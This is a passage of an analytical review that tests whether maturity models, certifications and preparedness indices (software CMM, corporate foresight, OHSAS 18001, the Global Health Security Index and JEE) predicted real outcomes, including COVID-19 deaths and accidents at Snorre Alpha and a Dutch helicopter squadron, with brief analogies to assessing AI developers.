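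About 58% of the defects found before delivery were severe. With each additional maturity level, the chance that such a defect was severe fell by about 2.7 percentage points, after allowing for the size and complexity of the software and the clarity of its requirements. The estimated effect was several times larger for defects that users found after delivery. So in this firm the process removed more than the easy mistakes. Harter and colleagues report a less encouraging result at Hewlett-Packard, where a nine-year programme cut the density of all defects by a factor of six but that of serious and critical defects by a factor of only two and a half, so serious defects probably made up a larger share of those that remained.

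The main problem with the twenty-year study is that other things changed over the same period, as the staff got to know the system and programming tools improved. The firm fell from level 3 back to level 2 in the thirteenth year, which helps a little to separate the effect of maturity from that of time, but a single drop is weak evidence. A higher level helped more when the software was large or complex, and less when the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete. This matters for emerging risks because a team watching for a danger that nobody has described yet is working with something like incomplete requirements, though the analogy is loose.

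Software is also an unusually well-studied case. Li Helgesson, Höst and Weyns, in *A Review of Methods for Evaluation of Maturity Models for Process Improvement*, found little consistency in how researchers evaluate maturity models. They wanted to compare how effective the models are, but the published data on most of them were not good enough.

### Foresight in 2008, profits in 2015

Rohrbeck derived his foresight model from interviews at 19 companies. *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) later tested the model by scoring companies in the autumn of 2008 and checking their performance seven years later. Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 firms, most of them large European multinationals; 135 took part, and 83 gave complete and consistent answers. They found profit figures for 70 of the 83, and market values for the 42 listed on a stock exchange.

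They did not expect more foresight to be better for everyone. Quick reflexes matter more in table tennis than in chess, as they put it, so they compared each firm's foresight with how much it needed. The scoring worked like this:

1. A manager answered 35 questions about the firm's foresight, each on a five-point scale. The questions fell into three groups: perceiving (noticing change), prospecting (working out what it means) and probing (trying out responses).
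2. Rohrbeck and Kum averaged the answers in each group and turned the average into a level. An average below 2 gave level 1, from 2 to just under 3 gave level 2, from 3 to just under 4 gave level 3, and 4 or more gave level 4.
3. The firm's maturity was the lowest of its three levels.
4. The manager answered another ten questions about how complex and how volatile the firm's surroundings were. These gave two more levels, and the higher of the two was the firm's need for foresight.
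5. The difference between need and maturity put the firm in one of four groups.

| Group | Maturity compared with need | Share of the 83 firms in 2008 | Average profitability in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 36% | 16% |
| Neurotic | Higher | 16% | About 10% |
| Vulnerable | One level lower | 48%, together with "in danger" | About 10% |
| In danger | Two or more levels lower | | About 9% |

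Because the groups depend on cut-offs, a small change in one answer can move a firm from one group to another. Suppose a firm reaches level 3 or better on perceiving and prospecting, its need is at level 3, and its answers to the 12 probing questions add up to 35 points. The average is 2.92, so probing is at level 2 and the firm counts as vulnerable. If the manager had ticked 4 instead of 3 on one of those questions, the average would have been exactly 3 and the firm would have counted as vigilant.

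Vigilant firms did much better. Rohrbeck and Kum called the most profitable fifth of each industry outperformers and the least profitable fifth underperformers. In 2015, vigilant firms made up 63% of the outperformers but 24% of the underperformers, and none of the outperformers were classed as neurotic or in danger. Vigilant firms had an average profitability of 16%, against an industry average of 12%. Among the listed firms, vigilant ones grew in market value by 75% over the seven years, against 25% for the whole sample.

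However, Rohrbeck and Kum's way of judging these gaps is hard to defend. They called any difference above 15% significant, regardless of the number of firms. They describe ten vigilant outperformers, which implies about 16 outperformers in all, and the 24% of underperformers that were vigilant would fit 4 out of 17. In groups that small, a gap of more than 15 percentage points in either direction would occur about three times in ten even if foresight made no difference. The actual gap was 39 points. If the counts were 10 out of 16 and 4 out of 17, a standard exact test gives a probability of about 4% for a gap at least that large arising by chance. The main result would probably have passed an ordinary significance test, but only narrowly, and it was one of several comparisons they ran.

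Rohrbeck and Kum also tested whether good management alone could explain both good foresight and good profits. In 2008, the outperformers were less well prepared than the underperformers, whereas if good management were the only cause, the vigilant firms should already have been ahead. Rohrbeck and Kum suspect that successful firms had seen no need to prepare. The vigilant firms' advantage appeared only after foresight had had time to work, which supports the explanation that foresight improved their results.

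It also weakens their finding that 40% of vigilant firms had moved up to a higher performance group by 2015, compared with 9% of the rest. Firms that start near the bottom have more room to rise, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one, so some of the vigilant firms would have moved up anyway. A return to normal does not explain why so many ended up in the top fifth, because it only takes a firm back to the middle. The result for growth in market value has a similar problem. Its starting values came from 2008, when share prices were collapsing in the financial crisis, so firms whose shares had fallen further had more to regain.

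The firms also rated themselves. The managers who filled in the questionnaire worked in areas such as innovation, market research and foresight itself, so many were judging their own work. Rohrbeck's earlier fieldwork included interviews with the people who were supposed to use the results, but the survey had no such check. Still, the managers had some reason to be honest, since nobody outside would see their answers and each firm got a benchmarking report in return.

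That reason would disappear if the score had consequences. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that shareholders could use it to hold managers to account, and that policymakers could make it a formal requirement. A firm could then improve its rating by exaggerating its foresight, or by describing its surroundings as calmer than they are, which would lower its assessed need for foresight. Someone who sincerely expects little change would lower that need without trying to cheat.

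The neurotic firms had more foresight than they needed, according to the scoring, but were no more profitable than the vulnerable firms. Their market value fell by 6% on average, the worst result of any group. Only a handful of the 42 listed firms can have been neurotic, so the figure could easily be due to chance. If the figure is right, though, moving up a maturity ladder is sometimes a mistake. Rohrbeck and Kum report no results for maturity on its own, so their study supports matching foresight to need but does not show that a higher level predicts higher profits.

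Profit is a poor measure of whether a company foresaw risks. Rohrbeck and Kum chose their case studies only from firms that had followed the predicted pattern. The successes they describe are mostly new products, such as sugar-free chocolate, mobile wallets and cars that appealed to younger drivers. The failures are mostly missed markets, such as a chemical supplier that did not see its main product becoming a cheap commodity. Noticing a new market early may well take some of the same skills as noticing a new danger. But the rewards differ, because a company that spends heavily to prevent harm to outsiders bears the cost itself. If the harm never comes, its accounts will look like those of a neurotic firm.

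### Safety certificates and who seeks them

Studies of workplace safety use an outcome closer to the one that matters here. Most of them concern OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety, which ISO 45001 has since replaced. Auditors certify a company if they find that it has the required procedures. Certification is pass-or-fail and lacks the levels of a maturity model, but it rests on the same premise.

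Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury figures for individual American workplaces. Certified workplaces were safer than others. This was partly a selection effect, since they already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces before they were certified.

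To separate selection from the effect of the certificate, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. For example, if both groups started with 5 injuries a year per 100 workers and the rate at the uncertified workplaces fell to 4.5, the rate at the certified ones would probably have fallen to 4.5 without the certificate too. If it fell to 3.6 instead, which is 20% lower than 4.5, they would attribute that 20% reduction to the certificate. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated a reduction of this size for all injuries and illnesses.

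They estimated a 24% reduction in cases where the worker moved to another job or to restricted duties. Hudson had described a company that lowered its count of lost-time injuries partly by moving injured people onto such duties. If certified workplaces had been doing the same, these cases should have risen, so the improvement does not seem to be just a matter of relabelling injuries. But a workplace that stopped recording some injuries would still look safer. Matching also accounts only for differences that the researchers can see, and a new manager who cares about safety might both apply for the certificate and cut injuries by other means.

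Spanish data look quite different. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, analysed a government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had the certificate. Managers reported their accidents over the previous two years:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
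| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Certified firms had fewer minor and serious accidents than uncertified firms, but roughly twelve times the rate of fatal ones. In this simple comparison, only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant. Once Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues allowed for industry and size, certified firms had significantly fewer minor accidents, but the difference was small. Certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents between firms, and 0.3% for serious ones.

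These rates do not show that certification causes deaths, because they are averages over firms, so one death in a very small firm counts for a great deal. Eleven deaths, each at a different firm with ten employees, would produce the whole figure for certified firms. Selection also ran the other way in Spain, where certificates were more common in branches of industry with more minor and serious accidents, with correlations above 0.6 across 51 branches. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that firms in dangerous industries want the certificate to improve their image, and that many of them adopt the standard mainly on paper.

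The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Firms in dangerous industries may have more reason to seek a certificate, while the safer workplaces within each industry find it easier to get one. Comparing all certified firms with all uncertified ones mixes these two effects. The American study followed the same workplaces over time and chose a suitable comparison group, so its estimate of the certificate's effect deserves more weight. The Spanish study is a good reason not to infer a firm's safety record from its certificate without knowing what the firm does.

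How much selection matters depends on who is using the score. A buyer looking for a safe supplier can use the certificate whether it made suppliers safer or merely attracted safe ones. A regulator considering making it compulsory needs to know which, because once every firm must have the certificate, it no longer distinguishes the firms that would have volunteered, and any benefit must come from the procedures themselves.

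Hospital accreditation had only a weak link with better results in one US study. Lam and colleagues, in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), compared hospitals accredited by private bodies with hospitals that state agencies had inspected instead. Older patients at the accredited hospitals were not meaningfully less likely to die within 30 days, though those with common medical conditions were slightly less likely to be readmitted. This suggests that patients gained little from the more prestigious label, but it does not show that inspection is useless, since the other hospitals were inspected too.

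### Harms too rare to count

Most of these studies use frequent outcomes, such as late projects, software defects and minor injuries, because it is hard to compare groups statistically with only a few events. Suppose that well-rated plants have half as many accidents of every kind as badly rated ones, and that a badly rated plant has ten minor injuries a year. A researcher who follows 100 plants of each type for a year will count about 1,000 minor injuries at the badly rated plants and 500 at the others, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

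A rarer disaster might strike a badly rated plant once in 1,000 years on average and a well-rated plant once in 2,000 years. After ten years, the researcher can expect about one disaster in the badly rated group and half a disaster in the well-rated group. There is a 22% chance that neither group will have had any. The rating is as good as in the first example, but to have a good chance of detecting the difference with a standard test, the researcher would need about 50,000 plant-years of data from each group, which would take 500 years to collect.

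The usual way around this is to study frequent events and assume that rare ones follow the same pattern. That is sometimes true, but the Spanish figures show why the assumption is risky. Construction had the most minor accidents of any sector, about 150 per 1,000 employees, but its fatal accident rate was only half the average. A mixed group of social and personal services had just 32 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the highest fatal accident rate of all. Deaths were so few that much of this may be noise, which is also why rare events are hard to study directly.

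Nuclear power is an extreme case because there have been far too few meltdowns to use them as an outcome. Studies of safety culture at American plants, including Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, have to use milder signs of trouble, such as unplanned shutdowns or inspectors' findings. Even a strong correlation between safety culture and these signs would not show whether the plants with the best scores are also the least likely to have a meltdown, because some severe accidents start with something nobody was measuring rather than with the everyday failures that such measures pick up.

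Occasionally a rare event hits many organisations at once and produces a result for each, as the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 did for banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management, using facts such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that person was, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, smaller falls in their share price on the worst days, and better overall performance.

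Of all these studies, this one comes closest to testing preparedness. The scores came before the crisis, the banks did not rate themselves, and the results included heavy losses as well as ordinary profits. The index also measured whether the person responsible for risk had any standing in the company, which can be hard to tell from a policy document. Selection is still a problem, because a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. The officer would then be more a sign of caution than a cause of it.

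There was also only one crisis, so the banks' results were not independent tests. They all depended on the same collapse in housing and credit. Bad loans were a familiar danger, even if most people underestimated them, and risk officers had decades of data on how borrowers default. The same index might predict much less in a crisis that began with a risk no bank had considered.

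## How national preparedness scores fared in the COVID-19 pandemic

Governments faced a crisis closer to that description in 2020. Epidemiologists had long expected a pandemic of some kind, but the virus was new, and at first nobody had a test, treatment or vaccine for it. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Global Health Security Index* (2019) had scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks, so researchers could compare scores from before the emergency with deaths in nearly every country. This comparison is probably the most direct test that any preparedness score has had.

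### How the Index works

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation concerned with nuclear and biological dangers, developed the Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. The Index gives each country a score from 0 to 100 instead of a maturity level, but it rests on the same premise as a maturity model. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country, using only public information, and grouped them into 34 indicators and six categories:

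| Category | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Safety in laboratories, immunisation, diseases that spread from animals |
| Detection and reporting | Laboratories, surveillance, trained epidemiologists |
| Rapid response | Emergency plans, exercises, communication with the public |
| Health system | Hospital capacity, medical supplies, infection control |
| International norms | Cross-border agreements, reporting duties, financing |
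| Risk environment | Effective government, public confidence, infrastructure, inequality |

Many questions had yes-or-no answers, which left the researchers little room for judgement and probably made the scores more reliable. The default weights for combining the answers came from discussions with a panel of 21 experts, so experts decided what mattered, as they had for the first software questionnaire and the foresight models. Anyone can check answers that come from public documents, but an undocumented capacity earns no points, and a plan can earn points even if nobody could carry it out.

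The average score was 40.2, and the headline finding was that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5.

### Why well-prepared countries seemed to do worse

The first comparisons were embarrassing for the Index. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which examined deaths. Seven of the 12 found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found fewer, and three found no significant link. (The total is 13 because one study found more deaths early in the pandemic and fewer later.)

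Many of the early studies that make preparation look useless or even harmful relied on official counts, and a country can count COVID-19 deaths only if it tests people and records why they died. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared official counts with estimates of all COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021. The official counts included about 75% of the deaths in high-income countries and 9% of those in sub-Saharan Africa. If both groups had lost 200 people per 100,000 to COVID-19, official figures would have shown 149 deaths per 100,000 in high-income countries and 18 in sub-Saharan Africa.

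The Index awards points for surveillance and laboratories, which also help a country detect more COVID-19 cases. A country with a high score could therefore look worse than one that missed more of its cases. Similarly, an AI developer that searches hard for problems with its models could look worse than one that does not, because it would have more incidents on record.

Age also distorted the comparison. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries tend to have both high scores and old populations. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* that age accounted for about 47% of the variation between countries in the share of infected people who died.

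### A comparison that corrects for both

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to remove both distortions. They studied 183 countries in four steps:

1. They took estimates of each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. These include people whose COVID-19 nobody diagnosed. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute in Seattle.
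2. They calculated how many people of each age would have died if the country had had the same COVID-19 death rates as the United States, and added these up.
3. They divided the first number by the second to get a "comparative mortality ratio".
4. They compared this ratio with the country's score, allowing for income per person.

For example, a country that had 15,000 excess deaths but would have had 10,000 at American rates has a ratio of 1.5. A country with many old people has a higher expected number of deaths, so this does not by itself raise its ratio.

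Before the age correction, the correlation between scores and excess death rates was 0.11, which was not statistically significant. After the correction, it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure, though this accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. After allowing for income, each additional five points on the Index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. Two equally rich countries 20 points apart would therefore differ by 0.84 on average, a large gap compared with the world average of 1.79.

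The United States was an exception, with the highest score but a higher mortality ratio than 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study. Ledesma and colleagues point to policies that varied by state, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public.

Their main analysis used the Index's 2021 edition, which its makers had revised after seeing the pandemic's first year. According to the GHS Index website, the topics of the new and revised questions included scaling up tests for new pathogens, communicating risk and dealing with misinformation. The 2021 edition therefore had some benefit of hindsight, but the analysis produced nearly identical results with the 2019 edition.

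A more serious problem appeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates of excess deaths with two others:

| Source of the excess death estimates | Change in the mortality ratio per five points on the Index | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | +0.07 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
| *The Economist* | +0.01 | −0.05 to 0.08 |

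The link disappeared with either of the other sources. The estimates differ mostly for countries with low scores. IHME's were generally two to three times as high as the WHO's in countries scoring below 40. Many of these countries do not record deaths reliably, so all three groups filled the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two relied too heavily on official counts, and they may be right, since a study in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. But if a model assumes that weak health systems lead to more deaths, its estimates will correlate with any index that gives weak health systems low scores, and that correlation would be poor evidence that the index works.

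Three members of the study team worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and two worked at the Gates Foundation, which helped to pay for the Index. The team reported the unfavourable results but still concluded that the study "confirms" the expected benefit of preparedness. "Confirms" is too strong, because the finding depends on which estimate of deaths is right.

### Other ways of dividing the same world

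Bollyky and colleagues also started from IHME's estimates and corrected for age and undercounting, but they reached the opposite conclusion, finding no meaningful link with the Index or any of its categories. They split the outcome into infections per person and deaths per infection, which could make a modest link with total deaths disappear. They also adjusted for more factors, including altitude, body weight and air pollution.

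Islands had somewhat lower scores than other places on average (35 against 39), but far fewer excess deaths. Across 145 non-island jurisdictions, higher scores were associated with fewer age-adjusted excess deaths (a correlation of −0.53), but across 49 island jurisdictions the correlation was only −0.17 and not significant. Many islands had kept the virus out by closing their borders, which made much of what the Index measures less important. The Index even gave more points to countries that had not restricted trade or travel because of disease, and outside the islands, countries with more points on this indicator had more deaths.

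The split makes sense, but the researchers chose it after it was well known that islands had done well. The excess death estimates also came from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME leads, so the stronger correlation is not independent support for the 2023 result.

In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (July 2026) avoided modelled death counts by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly records from 2015 to 2024. They projected each country's 2015–2019 trend in deaths forward and calculated how far actual deaths exceeded it.

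Countries with higher scores had significantly lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when Jang and colleagues analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and was no longer significant in most years. Advanced economies averaged a score of 58 and emerging economies 47, and emerging economies had more excess deaths. Such a difference between two groups can produce a correlation across all 59 countries even if the score does not predict which countries within a group will do better. Jang and colleagues conclude that the Index is mainly a marker of wider capacity, such as wealth and stable institutions.

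This is a serious but not decisive challenge to the Index. Each group had only a few dozen countries, so the study could easily have missed a modest link, and it excluded most poor countries because it required complete records. The result is still a concern for anyone using the Index to choose between similar countries, because the Index's 140 questions aren't needed to know that rich countries tend to do better than poorer ones.

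Researchers had data on nearly 200 countries and a fairly obvious outcome to measure, deaths, yet their conclusions still depended on which estimates they used, what they adjusted for and how they grouped the data. Studies of AI developers would leave even more room for disagreement, because there are only about a dozen developers and no agreed measure of harm.

### American states and known diseases

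Comparing American states removes some of these problems, because the states have similar systems for recording deaths. *Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index as a Predictor* (Keim and Lovallo, 2021) found no significant link between states' scores on the index and their excess deaths from March to August 2020. The index combines well over a hundred measures of each state's preparedness.

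*State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) tested the same index and a simpler one with ten indicators, from the non-profit Trust for America's Health. The two indices had a correlation of 0.63, which is reasonable convergent validity, but neither predicted deaths well. Boyce compared each index with excess deaths and officially recorded COVID-19 deaths in three periods of 2020. Three of the 12 results were statistically significant. In two, states with higher scores had more recorded deaths in the spring. In the third, states that scored higher on the larger index had fewer excess deaths in the summer and early autumn, but one favourable result in 12 could easily be due to chance.

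Many of the better-prepared states were in the Northeast and Midwest, which the virus hit early, when doctors and officials knew least about it, so the spring result probably does not mean that preparation did harm. A well-prepared organisation can likewise look worse than others if disaster strikes it first, because the others have more time to learn.

The WHO's Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is a voluntary maturity model in which assessors rate a country on 49 indicators, each with five levels from "no capacity" to "sustainable capacity". *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* describes the process as a self-evaluation by local experts, followed by a visit from an outside team.

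*Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) compared JEE scores in 91 countries with deaths from familiar infectious diseases in 2019 and from COVID-19. Countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from the familiar diseases, after adjustment for age, wealth, access to health care and other factors. For COVID-19, higher scores were associated with more deaths after three months, but the association was not significant after six months or a year. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that, in 96 countries, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia but not with fewer deaths from COVID-19.

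This contrast matters for emerging risks because it suggests that a score that works for known dangers can fail for a new one. Jain and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The JEE checks whether a country has laboratories and tests, but not whether it can expand testing quickly, which every country had to do at once for a new disease. By April 2020 the United States had carried out nearly four million tests and Nigeria about 7,000.

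But the contrast may be smaller than it looks, because Jain and colleagues used modelled estimates for the familiar diseases and official counts for COVID-19. Official counts make well-prepared countries look worse. They adjusted for differences in testing in one of their COVID-19 analyses, but this probably removed only part of the bias.

### Built to find gaps, used to rank

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the indices. They argue that total deaths on a given date are a crude summary of a pandemic, because a country might do well before vaccines arrive and badly afterwards, or save lives while causing great social harm. Their main argument is that the indices were meant to find gaps that countries should fill, not to forecast outcomes. In their view, the capacities that the indices measure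 are necessary but not sufficient, because political leaders have to use them and the public has to cooperate. Countries cannot hold one another accountable for having good leaders or trusting citizens, so it is reasonable to measure the capacities they can build.

That is a fair defence of using an index for self-improvement, but only if filling the gaps improves results. Many of the islands had low scores and few deaths, which also casts doubt on the word "necessary".

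People also treated the Index as more than a list of gaps. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's launch announcement, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Prepared*, co-chair Sam Nunn called it a tool for citizens to "hold their government officials accountable". Crosswalk's *U.S. Is Best-Prepared Country to Handle a Pandemic, 2019 Study Finds* (2020) quotes President Trump telling reporters at the White House that "the United States, we're rated No. 1". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic* compared countries' scores with their responses and described the United States as first in its class but struggling. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19*, published in April 2020 to correct misconceptions about the American score, stressed that no country was fully prepared. That was right, but the Index had also given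 the United States 83.5 out of 100 and first place, which were easier to repeat.

The makers' side was also inconsistent about prediction. Ledesma and colleagues wrote that the Index was not intended as a predictive model, yet they presented its link with lower mortality as evidence that preparedness works. CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* quotes the senior researcher, Jennifer Nuzzo, saying that countries which had invested beforehand "had much better outcomes overall". Using this correlation to support the Index means also accepting poor correlations as evidence against it.

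### Having a capacity and using it

The parts of the Index differed greatly in how well they predicted deaths. These are some of the correlations that Ledesma and colleagues found with the age-adjusted mortality ratio, where a more negative number means that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths:

| What the Index scored | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness of government | −0.60 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
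| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| A national emergency plan | −0.23 |
| Exercises to practise response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

Plans, exercises and emergency operations, which an assessor of preparedness would normally ask about first, were among the weakest predictors of lower mortality. Government effectiveness was the strongest. These figures are not adjusted for income, and rich countries tend to have effective governments, but the link with government effectiveness remained after Ledesma and colleagues accounted for income. The risk environment category, which includes government effectiveness, was also the only one still linked with lower mortality when they used the WHO's and *The Economist*'s estimates instead.

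The total score hid this difference. The United States ranked 30th among the 57 high-income countries on risk environment but first overall, because strength in laboratories and hospitals could make up for weakness elsewhere. Grim's rule for foresight gives a group of practices the level of its weakest member. That rule would have made the weakness easier to see, but it would also have lowered countries' scores for gaps that hardly mattered in this pandemic.

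Bollyky and colleagues found no link with the risk environment, but they found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another, and where corruption was low. They estimate that, if the relationship is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level might have prevented about 40% of infections. Causation is a large assumption, because trust goes along with low inequality and much else. Still, the general point is plausible, since tests and plans save few lives if officials delay using them or people ignore the advice. Boyce notes that a single political decision can determine whether and when a government uses its capacities.

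A country's will and ability to act are harder to score than the existence of a plan, although outsiders can measure them in part, at least roughly, as they do in the risk environment category. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be evidence about who can stop a release, whether that person has ever done so, and what happened to them afterwards. A published procedure for stopping a release is much easier to find, but in the pandemic, similar documents were a poor predictor of which countries would cope.

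## Accidents at organisations that had been rated well

Death rates can show that a preparedness score was misleading, but they rarely show why. Accident investigators can get closer to the reason because they interview the people involved and reconstruct their decisions. In two cases, researchers had also surveyed the organisation's safety culture before the accident, so what staff said about their work can be compared with what investigators later found.

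### The Snorre Alpha blowout

Stian Antonsen studied Snorre Alpha, an oil platform off the Norwegian coast. In a 2003 safety culture survey there, people marked how far they agreed with a series of statements, and the results were favourable. Late in 2004 the platform's operator, Statoil, lost control of a well, and gas engulfed the platform. Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes the relationship he found as inverse, meaning that the survey results were good where the investigators found weaknesses.

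Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, reconstruct what happened, drawing partly on the investigation reports. In the mid-1990s, work on the well had worn away part of its steel casing and cut holes in it. The company that then ran the platform covered the damage with an inner pipe 2.5 kilometres long instead of replacing the casing. By 2004, Statoil wanted to seal the bottom of the old well and drill a new one from higher up. The plan went wrong in stages:

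1. The first version left a plug in place deep in the well, so that high-pressure gas from below would never reach the damaged casing.
2. The unit managing the reservoir asked for concrete below the plug, partly to comply with an industry standard on sealing wells. To get the concrete in, the crew would have to make holes in the plug.
3. The operator of the perforating tool suggested making the holes before the crew pulled out the inner pipe, because the pipe would help to guide the tool.
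4. A planning meeting on 2 November accepted both changes. Nobody properly worked out what would happen when the crew then pulled the pipe, with the plug open and the holes in the casing exposed.
5. The planners postponed a meeting about the risks until 19 November. The rig finished its previous job two days early, work on the well began on the 19th, and the risk meeting never took place.

Each change was reasonable on its own, and one came from an attempt to follow a safety standard. Wackers and Coeckelbergh add that the unit's leaders had made "delivery on production" the overriding goal, and that the organisation suppressed employees' critical remarks about control of the well. A safety culture survey should detect both problems.

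However, the survey may have been right about the people on the platform. A unit on land planned the operation with little involvement from the drilling organisation offshore, although some of the offshore staff remembered the holes in the casing. About 35 people stayed on board after the blowout and brought the well under control. Wackers and Coeckelbergh give much of the credit to their experience, trust in one another and regular emergency exercises, which are signs of a good safety culture. An assessor who interviews only an AI developer's safety team could be misled in the same way, since other people may decide when to release a model.

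The organisation also changed around the time of the survey. Statoil took over the platform in 2003 and was replacing the drilling contractor while it planned the work on the well. Some of what the investigators criticised may not have existed when people filled in the questionnaire.

### A helicopter and a lamp post

Time is less of a problem in Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues' own study, where the survey and the accident were only a few weeks apart. In September 2013 they surveyed a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force, using a questionnaire based on Hudson's safety culture ladder. It had 28 questions on nine topics, and for each question staff chose which of five descriptions best fitted their workplace. Each description matched one level of the ladder, but they were listed in random order and worded to try to hide which was best. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 staff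 replied.

In October, one of the squadron's helicopters returned from a training mission. A marshaller, who guides aircraft on the ground, directed the crew to a parking spot. They thought it was too close to another helicopter and decided to park on the other side of that helicopter. The marshaller walked off, annoyed, and the crew carried on without one. The co-pilot noticed a lamp post, judged that it was far enough away and did not mention it. The pilot saw it too but was concentrating on the edge of the parking area. The rotor blades hit the post as the helicopter turned.

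Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues took no part in the official investigation. They matched 36 of its 47 findings to topics in their survey:

| Topic | Most common answer to each survey question, as a level from 1 to 5 | What the accident investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules | 5 (63% of replies), 4 (45%) | The crew used non-standard radio calls and made a left turn without clearance from the loadmaster |
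| Freedom to make safety decisions | 5 (87%), 5 (42%), 4 (53%) | The crew rejected the parking spot as unsafe and chose another |
| Balancing safety and the mission | 5 (52%), 4 (45%), 5 (38%) | Nobody wrote a report on the site's risks after inspecting it |
| Openness | 5 (46%), 5 (50%), 4 (48%), 5 (42%) | The co-pilot did not mention the lamp post |
| Awareness of one's own limits | 4 (55%), 4 (62%), 4 (74%), 5 (73%) | The marshaller, a tent and some bystanders distracted the crew |
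| Learning lessons | 1 (39%), 4 (44%) | A taxiing helicopter had hit a container three years earlier |

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey had little predictive value except in reverse, because the investigation named traits the survey had counted as strengths, such as the crew's freedom to decide, as causes of the accident.

The claim about reverse prediction goes too far. Supporting it would require comparing many squadrons and finding that the better-rated ones had more accidents, but this study covers only one squadron and one accident. Some of the matching is also doubtful. The finding that the crew's awareness suffered because human attention is limited counts as level 1, although attention is limited in every squadron. Four of the six findings on rule breaking only state what the regulations require. The survey did contain one warning sign, since the most common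 answer to the question about what follows a safety report was that nothing changes, and a similar accident had happened before.

The two methods also differ in scope, because the survey covered what was typical of the squadron and the investigators studied one crew on one day. Suppose that crews in a mature squadron fail to mention an obstacle on one flight in 100, and crews in an immature squadron on one flight in ten. The mature squadron will have far fewer accidents of this kind. But after each one, in either squadron, investigators will find a crew that did not speak up, and their reports will look much the same.

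Still, the study is good evidence that a squadron can score well on openness and have an accident in which openness failed. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues acknowledge that the staff may have described their own behaviour too favourably. Questionnaires can differ from other evidence even when nothing has gone wrong. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, found that questionnaire answers and interviews differed at the Norwegian National Rail Administration, and argued that questionnaires alone are not enough. A weakness of questionnaires may therefore explain part of the gap between the ratings and the investigators' findings in both accident studies. An appraisal that included interviews and documents, as the CMM's did, might have come closer to those findings.

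### Hindsight and selection

People judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out. After the blowout on Snorre Alpha, company rules called for full evacuation. The platform manager kept some of the crew on board, and they broke several safety regulations to restore main power, which they needed to pump heavy mud into the well. Wackers and Coeckelbergh treat this as the imaginative response that saved the platform. If the gas had ignited, an inquiry would probably have listed the same decisions among the causes of the deaths. The Dutch crew also used their own judgement in turning down a parking spot that looked unsafe, but they hit a lamp post.

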